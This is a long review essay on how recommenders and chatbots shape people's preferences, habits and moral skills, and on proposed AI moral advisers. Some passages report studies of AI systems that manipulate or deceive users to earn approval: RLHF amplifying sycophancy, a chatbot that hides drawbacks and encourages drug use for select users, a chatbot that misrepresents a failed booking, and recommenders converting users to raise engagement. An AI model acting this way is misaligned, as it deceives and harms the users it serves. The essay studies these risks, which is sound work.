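Penalising a system for shifting people's tastes assumes that someone knows which tastes to protect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by letting the reward function change with the person's state of mind. In their main example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates them at +100 from then on. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them loses 100 once and then gains 100 per round, so it converts him whenever it counts at least three rounds.

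They compare eight possible objectives and find serious faults in all of them. Five are enough to show the pattern.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system converts him, because he will approve afterwards |
| Bob's at the end | The same, even over a single round |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even after he begins to have doubts |
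| Bob's now, ignoring all later rounds | The system may show clickbait, which pays at once and costs trust later |
| Every version of Bob, who must all prefer the system's influence to its doing nothing | The versions disagree, so the system may do nothing at all |

Respecting a person's original wishes can backfire in another way. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable, even after he stopped wanting to be a poet.

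A longer time horizon gives a system more opportunities to change people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it can also make the system account for the eventual downsides. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Kanwal and Tran would judge how a person's preferences change instead of choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. On their view, the changes should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and the person should endorse them on reflection. This is close to what autonomy requires, but a system would still have to find out what its user endorses on reflection, and it won't learn that from her clicks.

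A platform could ask a user what she wants to see. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses surveys, a choice between several feeds, and recommenders that people can instruct in ordinary language. A user who noticed how many humiliation videos she was watching could tell the feed to stop showing them. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is that users often do not want to state their preferences. Even when they do, the platform has to give their answers more weight than their clicks.

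### Nudges that adjust to the user

A canteen manager who puts fruit by the till and cakes on a back shelf nudges everyone in the queue the same way. The arrangement will be the same tomorrow, and anyone can see it and complain. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that uses large amounts of data about people and keeps updating itself. *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* (Simion, 2025) contrasts the fixed, visible cues of an ordinary nudge with the opaque, constantly changing cues of a hypernudge.

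A canteen that used hypernudging would rearrange its shelves for each customer. Someone who walked past the cakes on Monday might find one beside the coffee on Tuesday, at the hour when she usually gives in. If she resisted again, the system would use her refusal as data for its next attempt, whereas a fixed nudge would stay the same. She would also find it hard to complain, because no two customers would see the same shelves and she would have no ordinary arrangement to compare hers with.

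The speed warnings in European cars are fixed nudges by this test, because they follow the same published rules for every driver. Simion counts navigation apps as hypernudges because they redistribute traffic by criteria that drivers can't see. That seems to stretch the term, since most of their adjustments respond to traffic, not to the driver's weaknesses. A clearer case would be an app that learned which drivers accept a detour after a reassuring message and sent the message only to them.

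Simion argues that hypernudges leave people too little time and distance to reflect on what they are doing. Whether they do depends partly on how well they work, and even ordinary nudges may work less well than their reputation suggests. Researchers who pool the published experiments find a moderate average effect, but successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. Correcting for this publication bias makes the average much smaller, and some corrected estimates are close to zero.

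Suppose, for example, that ten teams test a reminder that raises sign-ups by one percentage point. By chance, they measure changes of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, which average 1. If journals publish only the three highest results, a reader who pools the published studies will conclude that the reminder adds 4 points.

A few nudges can work well even when the average effect is near zero, and defaults are a plausible candidate. Hypernudges can exploit this because a platform can try thousands of variations and keep the ones that work on each user. But the platform can also overestimate their effects, as journals do, because the best result among a thousand variations in a noisy test is usually partly due to chance. The evidence on AI systems is still thin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies in which their influence on people lasted, but calls for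 more research under realistic conditions, including on the systems that distribute content on social media.

But a system can have an incentive to change people even if it can change them only slightly. Suppose the user clicks on Y with probability 0.49 at first and 0.51 after seeing it once. Ten rounds of Y then yield an expected 0.49 + 9 × 0.51 = 5.08 clicks, more than the 5.0 from X.

### Feedback loops and coevolution

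A recommender's advice changes what people do, and what they do becomes the data for its next advice. Researchers call the long-run result of this feedback loop human-AI coevolution, because people and the system keep adapting to each other.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and rearranged their feeds. This unintended retraining kept engagement higher after the campaign ended. Because the experiment was randomised, it is better evidence of a feedback loop than any simulation, although it doesn't show that users' underlying tastes changed.

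Coevolution can also have opposite effects on individuals and on the population. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. They distinguished individual diversity, the range of things one person chooses, from systemic diversity, the range people choose collectively. Some research on online shops has found that recommenders increase individual diversity while reducing systemic diversity.

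A recommender can broaden what each person reads while narrowing what the group reads. Suppose Ann reads two books about gardens, Ben two about war and Cara two about cookery, making six titles in all. A recommender then suggests to each of them books that the other two enjoyed, along with a popular thriller. Now all three read the same four books: one about gardens, one about war, one about cookery and the thriller. Each reader has gone from two titles to four and from one subject to four, but the group has gone from six titles to four.

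Outsiders find it difficult to measure such effects on real platforms. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that experiments that give recommendations to one group and withhold them from another can be biased, because people in the second group still see what the first group buys, posts and talks about. Similarly, drivers without a navigation app still sit in traffic that other people's apps have rerouted. Platforms run many experiments of their own but seldom let outside researchers see the results.

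### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Chatbots learn from behaviour too. After a model has learned to write from a huge body of text, people pick the answer they prefer from pairs it has produced. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward again depends on what people do, and an answer can earn it by being right or by being pleasant to hear.

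Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how a small bias among the people rating a chatbot's answers becomes a larger one in the chatbot. In an idealised version of the training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high rewards.

Suppose users mention a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, the reward model learns a gap between the two answers that multiplies the weight of agreement by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when β, the strength of training, is 1. The weights become 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 for agreeing and 0.7 for correcting, so the chatbot agrees 39% of the time. When β is 4,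 the multiplier is 1.5⁴, or about five, and the chatbot agrees 68% of the time. Strong training can therefore use a mild preference among raters to turn a model that usually corrects people into one that usually flatters them.

Raters seem more likely to choose answers that match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research that found this pattern in existing comparisons. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement than for correction, and that this difference in reward changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

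The proposed remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreeable answers to stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, this would keep agreement at 30%. The goal is limited, because a model that flattered people before this stage would keep doing so. Developers also need a reliable way to recognise when an answer endorses a false belief. This is much easier in arithmetic than in a quarrel between friends.

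Training a system on users' approval can teach it both to tell users what they want to hear, which is sycophancy, and to change users so that they reward it more, as the system with the two kinds of video did with video Y. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot to earn thumbs-ups from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it.

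In another set, users wanted support for a habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. The problem would barely have been visible in an average over all conversations, and standard tests for sycophancy often showed no deterioration. Mixing safety examples into the training helped little. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in a booking task it replaced one form of dishonesty with another. The chatbot stopped claiming to have booked a trip when the booking system had failed, and instead started talking the user out of going.

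These users were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to exploit, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does. Evidence from real users is less dramatic but consistent with these results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, making value judgements for them or leading them to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average.

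People may like such conversations partly because they want somebody else to decide, rather than because the chatbot has manipulated them. Either way, a company that trained on those thumbs-up ratings would reinforce the behaviour. Developers now also train models on material generated from written principles, which may weaken the incentive to flatter. But Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback still plays a central role.

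## How repeated guidance shapes habits, standards and skills

A prompt from a guidance system often changes only one action. After four months of speed assistance, the British drivers went back to speeding. Guidance has a lasting effect only if it changes the person in some way, such as by instilling a standard or habit, or by causing them to lose a skill.

Suppose the late driver has used her route app every morning for a year. She may now regard the fastest route as the proper one, so driving round the school feels like a mistake. She may turn into the side street out of habit, before the arrow appears. Or she may have stopped looking out for children. Each change could happen without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

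### Standards that come from algorithms

Digital normativity is the power of algorithms to set standards that people accept as normal and act on. *Digital Normativity* (Fourneret and Yvert, 2020) describes three forms.

An algorithm that learns from past behaviour tends to reproduce whatever was most common, good or bad. Suppose an email program learns two lines of sympathy from messages people have already written, then suggests them to everyone who writes to a bereaved colleague. After a few years, people may expect two lines and find a long letter odd.

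Algorithms often learn what people did but not why. A shop's software records that a man bought whisky, but not that it was a present for a neighbour. It recommends more whisky, he buys some, and the purchase reinforces the pattern. Fourneret and Yvert criticise this for treating the customer as an object, since his reasons play no part.

The last form arises when algorithms work well. If an algorithm predicts better than any human expert, relying on it alone can be reasonable. Efficiency then becomes the standard, and people may stop asking what the efficiency is for. A route app may find the fastest road more reliably than any taxi driver, but that doesn't show that drivers should take the fastest road.

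Fourneret and Yvert give the example of judges in Belgium, where the justice system uses algorithms to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after early release. A judge may overrule the estimate, but if she turns out to be wrong, people can accuse her of ignoring a verdict more objective than her own. Suppose the algorithm advises against release and the judge, who has met the prisoner, is 90% sure that he is safe. She runs a 10% risk of a scandal if she releases him, whereas nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended if she keeps him in prison. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would never release anyone against the algorithm's advice. Judges felt some of this pressure long before algorithms, but the algorithm adds a record of the warning.

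The larger worry is that people will gradually stop being subjects, meaning people who are free, responsible for what they do and the source of their own judgements. People become subjects through education, work and experience, and software can help, for instance when someone uses a search engine to learn enough to question an expert. But people may also hand over decisions that are tiring or that carry a responsibility they don't want. For Fourneret and Yvert, deciding means acting in doubt and risking error, so people who stopped deciding would also stop learning from their mistakes. Their 2019 draft of *Digital Normativity* goes further and suggests that algorithms could gain a form of moral autonomy at the expense of human autonomy.

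Fourneret and Yvert think the danger is greatest for later generations. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that people who lose their freedom resent it at first, while their descendants grow up unaware of the loss. People's contentment therefore doesn't prove that all is well. But La Boétie's observation can't show that any particular change is a loss of freedom, because people also grow up without things they don't need. Few adults who learned arithmetic with a calculator, for example, mind being poor at long division. Their article is an opinion piece with no measurements, so it explains how standards might shift but not how often they do.

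### Whether a prediction can bind anyone

Redaelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity*, agrees that accurate algorithms push people in certain directions but denies that accuracy alone can create an obligation. He starts from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who asked what gives moral demands their authority over us and answered that a desire becomes a reason only if the person can endorse it on reflection. Somebody who is furious with a colleague may want to send a cruel email, but that desire gives her no reason to send it if she can't endorse it after thinking it over.

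Redaelli applies the same test to algorithms' recommendations. He calls a recommendation "quasi-normative" until a person has considered and approved it. At that stage it already changes which options seem open and which seem sensible, so it isn't neutral, but it doesn't bind anyone. The term echoes the philosopher Don Ihde, who called robots "quasi-others" because people can deal with them somewhat as they deal with one another, although robots aren't human.

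Verbeek argues in *The Technological Mediation of Morality* that technologies help to form people as moral subjects. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Once a scan can reveal a serious condition, expecting a child involves decisions that earlier parents never faced, and even refusing the scan is a choice. The result does not oblige the parents to end the pregnancy or to continue it, so they still have to work out what they think is right.

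Redaelli seems correct about obligation. Suppose a chatbot accurately predicts that 87% of people in a user's position would take the job abroad and leave their ailing father behind. The user can conclude that he ought to go only by adding a premise that the prediction doesn't contain, such as that he should do what most people do. Predictions can still matter a great deal. If a cook learns that a dish will probably make a guest ill, she ought to change it, but only because she already had a duty not to harm her guests. Some philosophers reject Korsgaard's test because they hold that moral truths apply to people whether or not they endorse them, but they too would base the cook's duty on a moral truth and not on the accuracy of the forecast.

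This does less to settle Fourneret and Yvert's worry, which is about how people behave. Someone who never reflects can follow a quasi-normative recommendation as obediently as a real duty. Reflection can also fail if the system has already shaped the standards a person reflects with. If the email program taught her what a decent condolence message looks like, its next suggestion will seem decent to her. The judge may reflect, disagree and comply anyway to protect her career. Redaelli concludes that people remain responsible for the standards they adopt. In the judge's case, some of that responsibility belongs to whoever decides how the court treats a judge who disagreed with the algorithm and was wrong.

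### Moral work handed to objects

Objects can also change conduct without first changing anyone's idea of what is normal. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) describes setting off one morning in a bad mood, determined to break the law by not wearing his seat belt. The car flashed a light and then sounded an alarm so unpleasant that he gave in after twenty seconds. He wondered whether the morality was in him or in the car. He then had his mechanics disconnect the sensor, but engineers later invented a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes.

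Latour calls this kind of transfer "delegation". Visitors to a cold building in Paris kept leaving the door open. The managers could have tried to train every visitor, which was hopeless, or paid a porter, who might fall asleep. A mechanical door-closer shuts the door all day, with no need for trained visitors or a porter. Latour suggests judging how much work a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without her app, the late driver would have to learn the streets, listen for traffic news and decide for herself whether saving two minutes was worth driving past the school.

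A device can also require new behaviour from its users, which Latour calls "prescription". A door with a strong spring always closes, but it hits newcomers who walk through too slowly and bloodies their noses. Regular visitors have learned to be quick and to keep their distance from one another.

Latour concludes that much of a society's morality is in its machines, and that the total amount of morality grows as people build more of them. This is true if morality means good conduct from any cause. But it is an odd way to measure whether people have become better, because it would count Latour as a better person in a car with an automatic seat belt than in an older car without one.

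*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) develops Latour's ideas into a theory of how technologies "mediate" moral action, meaning that they help shape what people perceive and do. An infrared camera shows whether a tree is healthy but hides most of what the naked eye would see. A microwave oven encourages some actions and discourages others. Someone who buys one to cook quickly may end up regularly eating instant meals alone, which neither the buyer nor, presumably, the manufacturer planned. Verbeek infers that designers answer ethical questions whether they mean to or not, as the designer of the route app did by giving the school no weight. But they can't fully control the effects of their designs. Revolving doors, for example, were meant to keep out draughts but also kept out people in wheelchairs.

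In the Netherlands, the philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed that if engineers are shaping conduct anyway, they might as well do it deliberately, for example with showerheads that save water. Critics said that this would deprive people of freedom, and that without freedom their behaviour would not be moral, only what designers wanted. They also feared that engineers would settle moral questions that belong to democratic politics.

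Verbeek replies that laws limit freedom too, and few people feel that the ban on murder insults their dignity. He argues that technologies will influence people in any case, so designers should try to make that influence good, and they can often encourage an action without forcing it. He takes the worry about democracy more seriously, and proposes that users, pressure groups and companies assess a technology together while its designers can still change it.

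The comparison with law answers the complaint about dignity better than the complaint about morality. Someone who obeys the ban on murder could usually have broken it, so she can refrain because she values other people's lives. Similarly, a driver can slow down at a speed bump to protect children rather than her car's suspension. A speed limiter that she cannot override removes that choice, even if she approves of driving slowly.

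### Whether a device can form character

A person who has no choice about how to act might still be developing a good character. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that nobody is born virtuous. He argues that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building, and that lawmakers make citizens good by forming habits in them. If laws can form good character through habit, perhaps a seat-belt alarm can too.

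Aristotle also observed that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or "at the suggestion of another" without being a grammarian. She becomes one when she writes from her own knowledge of grammar. For Aristotle, virtue requires more than this, because the person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and settled character. A user who sends a kind message because her phone proposed it has done a kind thing, but she may not have met any of these conditions.

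The conditions describe someone who has finished learning. A child who says thank you because her father nudges her doesn't meet them either, and most parents think the nudging is worthwhile. So acting on a prompt can be a first step in learning. Whether the person learns more from there probably depends on how much of the act she performs herself, whether she sees the point of it, and whether she needs the prompt less over time.

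| Device | What the person does | What might remain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that sounds until the driver fastens her belt | Fastens the belt | A habit of fastening it before the alarm starts |
| Belt that straps the driver in automatically | Closes the door | Probably nothing |
| Accelerator that stops responding above the speed limit | Lets the pedal hold her back | Very little, judging by the British trial |
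| Assistant that reminds Flora to think of the cook, but less and less often | Thinks about her grandmother's feelings | A habit of thinking about the cook |

A seat belt alarm can teach people a useful habit, but the response is the same every time, so it gives them no practice in judging a new situation. Aristotle thought that good conduct could not be reduced to fixed rules and that people have to consider what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine or navigation. An honest person, for instance, has to judge whom to tell, when and how much.

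Aristotle also took pleasure and pain as signs of character. He thought a person who goes without an indulgence is temperate only if they do so gladly. By that standard, Latour had not yet acquired the virtue, because he swore as he buckled his seat belt. The drivers in the British trial had not acquired it either, because they came out more inclined than before to think that speeding would make them feel good.

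### The argument for moral deskilling

If people become good at moral judgement by practising it, they may become worse at it when a machine makes the judgements for them. Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in relation to soldiers before applying it more widely.

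In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) follows Aristotle in treating moral skill as practical knowledge of how to act well. A person with this skill may still lack virtue if they don't use it, or use it only to impress people. But without it, even someone with the best intentions will often do the wrong thing. Soldiers acquire it by repeatedly deciding when to use force and how much, and by learning from experienced people and from their own mistakes. Automated weapons and targeting software could take those decisions away from soldiers.

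She grants for the sake of argument that robots might one day choose targets more justly than soldiers do, with fewer civilian deaths, but still thinks something valuable would be lost. She argues that military virtues such as honour and compassion keep soldiers within the moral community, restrain them in war and make it possible for both sides to live in peace afterwards. War would be harder to distinguish from organised killing if no soldier needed those virtues.

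The usual safeguard is to keep a person in charge who can veto the machine. Vallor raises two objections. First, some systems give the operator only a fraction of a second to intervene, and an operator may have to watch dozens of machines at once. Second, supervisors need expertise to overrule a decision sensibly, and people gain that expertise by making similar decisions themselves. The first supervisors may have learned before the machines arrived, but their successors will not have had the chance. This second objection applies well beyond the army.

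Vallor doesn't think that automation always causes deskilling. She treats this as an empirical matter that depends on how people use a technology. Computers relieved many office workers of filing and copying and gave them more demanding work, and in the 1920s people wrongly feared that the telephone would ruin everyone's capacity for moral relationships. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* argues, however, that although automation eventually opened up new fields of human expertise in the past, present technical, economic and political conditions may prevent it from doing so again.

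Vallor proposes some ways to encourage upskilling, the opposite of deskilling. Armies could automate only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and leave soldiers plenty of others to practise on. Software could also point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their past decisions matched the standards of their profession. She doubts that simulations could replace real practice, because too little is at stake in them.

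Applying the argument to ordinary life raises a problem of scale, because a soldier may have few occasions to practise restraint in killing, while most people make moral decisions every day, with their families, at work and in shops. A route app removes only a few of these decisions, but a chatbot that someone consults about every quarrel removes many more. Practice also doesn't always improve people. Aristotle notes that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, and someone who has handled quarrels badly for twenty years may have little skill to lose by consulting a chatbot.

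### Evidence from navigation and medicine

Direct evidence that AI guidance weakens moral skill is scarce. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, a research proposal, argues that the technology is too new and too powerful for researchers to wait for long-term studies, and proposes philosophical analysis and psychological experiments instead. The best evidence so far concerns other skills. Researchers have looked for skill loss in navigation and medicine, both of which Aristotle compared to good conduct.

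Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. They questioned the participants in detail to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them explore virtual mazes without it.

In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to an object. They could remember where the right path lay in relation to the landmarks, which builds a mental map, or they could learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids", which is more like following a navigation app's instructions. The researchers then paired the paths differently. People with a mental map still found the objects, but those who followed the rule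 went the wrong way.

Drivers with more hours of GPS use did worse at finding their way. This could mean that people who get lost easily use GPS more, so the researchers invited everyone back about three years later. Only 13 came. Among them, those who had used GPS most in the meantime showed the steepest decline in spatial memory. Heavy users also hadn't thought they had a poor sense of direction to begin with. Both results suggest GPS use caused the decline, but one or two unusual people can produce a trend in a group of 13, and the researchers hadn't assigned drivers to use GPS or go without.

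Later findings are mixed. *How is GPS used?* summarises several studies in which people who depended more on GPS tended to be worse at learning the layout of new places and more anxious about finding their way. But *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older people who relied more on GPS had less confidence in their sense of direction but were not measurably worse at navigating. They may have developed the skill before GPS became common and kept it. If so, the greater risk is to people who never develop it. The philosopher Charles Ess similarly raises the possibility that people might never learn to pursue autonomy.

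There is better evidence that people who follow GPS along a route learn less about it than people who find their own way. Similarly, someone might ask a chatbot how to end a quarrel with her sister and follow its advice without learning why her sister was hurt. She would understand that quarrel less well, although her general ability to settle quarrels might be unaffected.

A study of doctors comes closer to moral attention, because their task was to notice something. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations.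 In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of about a fifth.

The comparison was not randomised. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors were busier in the second, so tiredness could explain part of the fall. Still, the effect is plausible, because a doctor who is used to a box appearing round anything suspicious may search the screen less actively without one. Moral attention could lapse in the same way, but a missed growth is a fairly clear error that other doctors can discover, while someone who overlooks a friend's distress may never find out.

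### Experiments on thinking with AI

Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI give better evidence of cause and effect, though most test whether people learn a new skill, not whether they lose an old one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17% lower than the same group on a later exam taken without help.

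A third group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. These students did even better in practice, scoring 127% higher than students who had never had AI, but on the exam, which they took without AI, the two groups did about equally well. The chatbot's design therefore prevented most of the harm, but practice scores were a very misleading measure of what the students had learned.

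Adults show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and those without one averaged 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who let the assistant write the code. Participants chose whether to ask for explanations, so those who did may have learned more because they were more curious.

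These results have limited relevance to moral skill. Flora, faced with the beef and the quinoa, could ask an assistant for a verdict or for the considerations on each side. The experiments give some reason to think she would learn more from the considerations. But mathematics and programming have answers that an examiner can mark, and moral skill also includes caring enough to act, which a quiz does not measure.

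The wider literature is still thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers. Of these, 584 reported empirical research, and only 21 of those were about AI. The 21 studies dealt mostly with abilities such as critical thinking and creativity. They relied heavily on self-reports, which are especially weak evidence here, as the British speed trial showed. The review deliberately covered only harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether the overall effect is good or bad. It also cites research that finds fears of widespread "digital dementia" greatly overstated.

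### Losing a skill and losing control

Even a proven loss of skill may not be serious. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS. A sailor with GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

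People can also lose control over an action while keeping the skill to perform it. In another of their examples, a person wants to protect a forest that a proposed development would clear, but he is short of time and asks an AI to write his public comment. If the draft misstates his position and goes out in his name, his action conflicts with his values, even though he has the skill to write the comment himself.

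| | Keeps control | Loses control |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the skill** | He writes the comment himself | He could write it, but a draft that misstates his view goes out |
| **Loses the skill** | The sailor uses GPS | Someone can no longer tell whether a message is fair, and sends whatever the chatbot drafts |

The sailor's case is reassuring partly because she chooses the destination and GPS only helps her reach it. She can also check it against what she sees, and if there are rocks ahead where the screen shows open water, she knows something is wrong. Parts of moral life are like this. Flora can let an app tell her which dish took the most resources to produce, and if she forgets how to look that up, she still has just as much control over what she eats.

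Her doubt about whether ecosystems matter in themselves is different, because it concerns what she should aim for. If an app answers that question badly, nothing she can observe will reveal the mistake. She can compare the answer with other people's views, but she still has to judge it herself, using a skill she may have stopped practising. Vallor's point about supervisors therefore applies to anyone who takes moral advice from a machine and intends to reject the bad advice.

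The moral skills people need to keep are therefore noticing when something is at stake, recognising advice that conflicts with their values, and being willing to refuse it. The late driver can forget every back street in town and still be in control of her journey, as long as she would see the children and turn round.

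## Designs for an AI moral adviser

An AI system could help someone with a moral decision by making it for her, applying her own principles, or questioning her until her view is clearer. Philosophers have proposed designs of all three kinds and a few others, mostly before chatbots could hold a sensible conversation about ethics. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, called all the proposals speculative and knew of no tool built specifically for moral improvement.

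The designs are easiest to compare on a single case. Nadia shares an office with Tom, who claims about £200 a month for taxi rides he never took. He has told her the money pays for his sick daughter's care. Nobody else knows, and Nadia has to decide whether to report him.

| Design | Where the values come from | What Nadia gets |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that decides | The designer, or a survey of other people | An instruction |
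| Adviser that applies the user's principles | Nadia, who states them beforehand | A recommendation |
| Nudging robot | The designer | A prompt that makes one choice more likely |
| Socratic assistant | Nadia, who may revise them as she goes | Questions about her reasoning |
| Group of AI mentors | Several moral traditions | Arguments that disagree |
| Personalised model | Nadia's messages, posts and past choices | A statement of what would fit her, with reasons |

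### Machines that decide

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) uses the term "exhaustive enhancement" for designs in which the machine does all the moral thinking. The designer builds in a conception of morality, the machine applies it to the facts, and people carry out its decisions. A brain implant might control them directly, or a government might punish anyone who disobeyed. The philosopher Eric Dietrich thinks that ethical robots should replace humans altogether.

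For Nadia, the output might be "Report him today". Lara and Deckers raise five objections to such a system:

1. People disagree about which moral theory to build in. A machine that adds up benefits and harms might leave Tom alone, because £200 matters more to his daughter than to the firm. One that follows strict duties of honesty might tell Nadia to report him.
2. The machine can go wrong. After a programming error or a short circuit, it might issue instructions that conflict with everybody's values.
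3. It isn't a moral agent, so it can't really make moral judgements.
4. Moral progress would stop, because nobody could challenge the values in the machine. One built in the early nineteenth century might still be defending slavery.
5. Morality itself would die out. People would act on blind faith and lose the ability to judge for themselves.

Designers could try to avoid the first problem by asking the public. Researchers at MIT did this for driverless cars, asking more than two million people from over 200 countries whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash. The answers varied a lot between cultures, so a survey about Tom might only show Nadia that people disagree.

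The third objection has held up least well. Lara and Deckers imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some similar creatures on a beach. If the creatures spoke to him as he lowered them into the pot, he could see that his old rule about eating mussels no longer applied, whereas a computer would rely on features that somebody had specified in advance. This describes older software better than current language models, which respond to many details that nobody told them to look for and would almost certainly notice that the creatures were speaking. Lara and Deckers also think that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, which computers lack. They may be right, but an adviser who doesn't care can still give sound advice, as a bored accountant often does.

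In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) strengthen the fourth objection with the example of Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. A machine that consistently applied existing laws and norms would have told her to give it up.

The last objection applies even to a machine that is always right, because Nadia still wouldn't know why she was reporting Tom. She also couldn't easily find out that it was always right. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts thought one of its moves was a mistake until they saw how strong it was. In Go, the final score can help show whether a strange move was good. If a moral machine told Nadia to do something equally strange, she would have no similar way to check it.

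Still, Berber points out that if people obeyed a machine that really judged better than they do, wrongdoing would fall quickly, which none of the gentler designs can guarantee.

### An adviser that applies the user's principles

People often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software to help people meet their standards. It would take in the user's principles, gather the facts relevant to them, and recommend the option that best fits those principles. It could also rank the other options by fit.

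Few people could write their principles down, so the adviser might ask the user what she thinks is right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made adviser, such as one set up by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics but aren't sure what that requires.

Giubilini and Savulescu don't give a formula, but in a simple version Nadia might divide ten points among the values she cares about. The system would score each option from 0 to 10 on each value, multiply each score by the points she gave that value, and add up the results.

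| Option | Honesty | The child's welfare | Loyalty to Tom | Total if Nadia's points are 5, 3, 2 | Total if they are 7, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report Tom now | 10 | 2 | 0 | 56 | **74** |
| Give Tom a week to own up | 6 | 7 | 8 | **67** | 64 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 8 | 9 | 42 | 25 |

The adviser recommends giving Tom a week under the first set of points and reporting him now under the second, yet Nadia might describe both sets by saying that honesty matters most, then the child, then loyalty. The scores are just as debatable. Somebody has to make the moral judgement that giving Tom a week is worth 6 for honesty, and Nadia may never notice that anyone made it.

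Giubilini and Savulescu model their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" and compare the two point by point. In 1952 Firth suggested that to call an act right is to say that an observer with certain ideal qualities would react to it in a certain way, for instance by approving of it.

| Quality | Firth's ideal observer | The adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows all non-moral facts | Gathers the facts that matter by the user's principles |
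| Omnipercipient | Can picture and use all those facts at once | Handles far more information than a person can |
| Disinterested | Favours nobody just because of who they are | The same, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
| Dispassionate | Unaffected by emotion | The same, though it may advise the user which emotions are appropriate |
| Consistent | Judges like cases alike | Gives the same advice for the same principles, facts and request |
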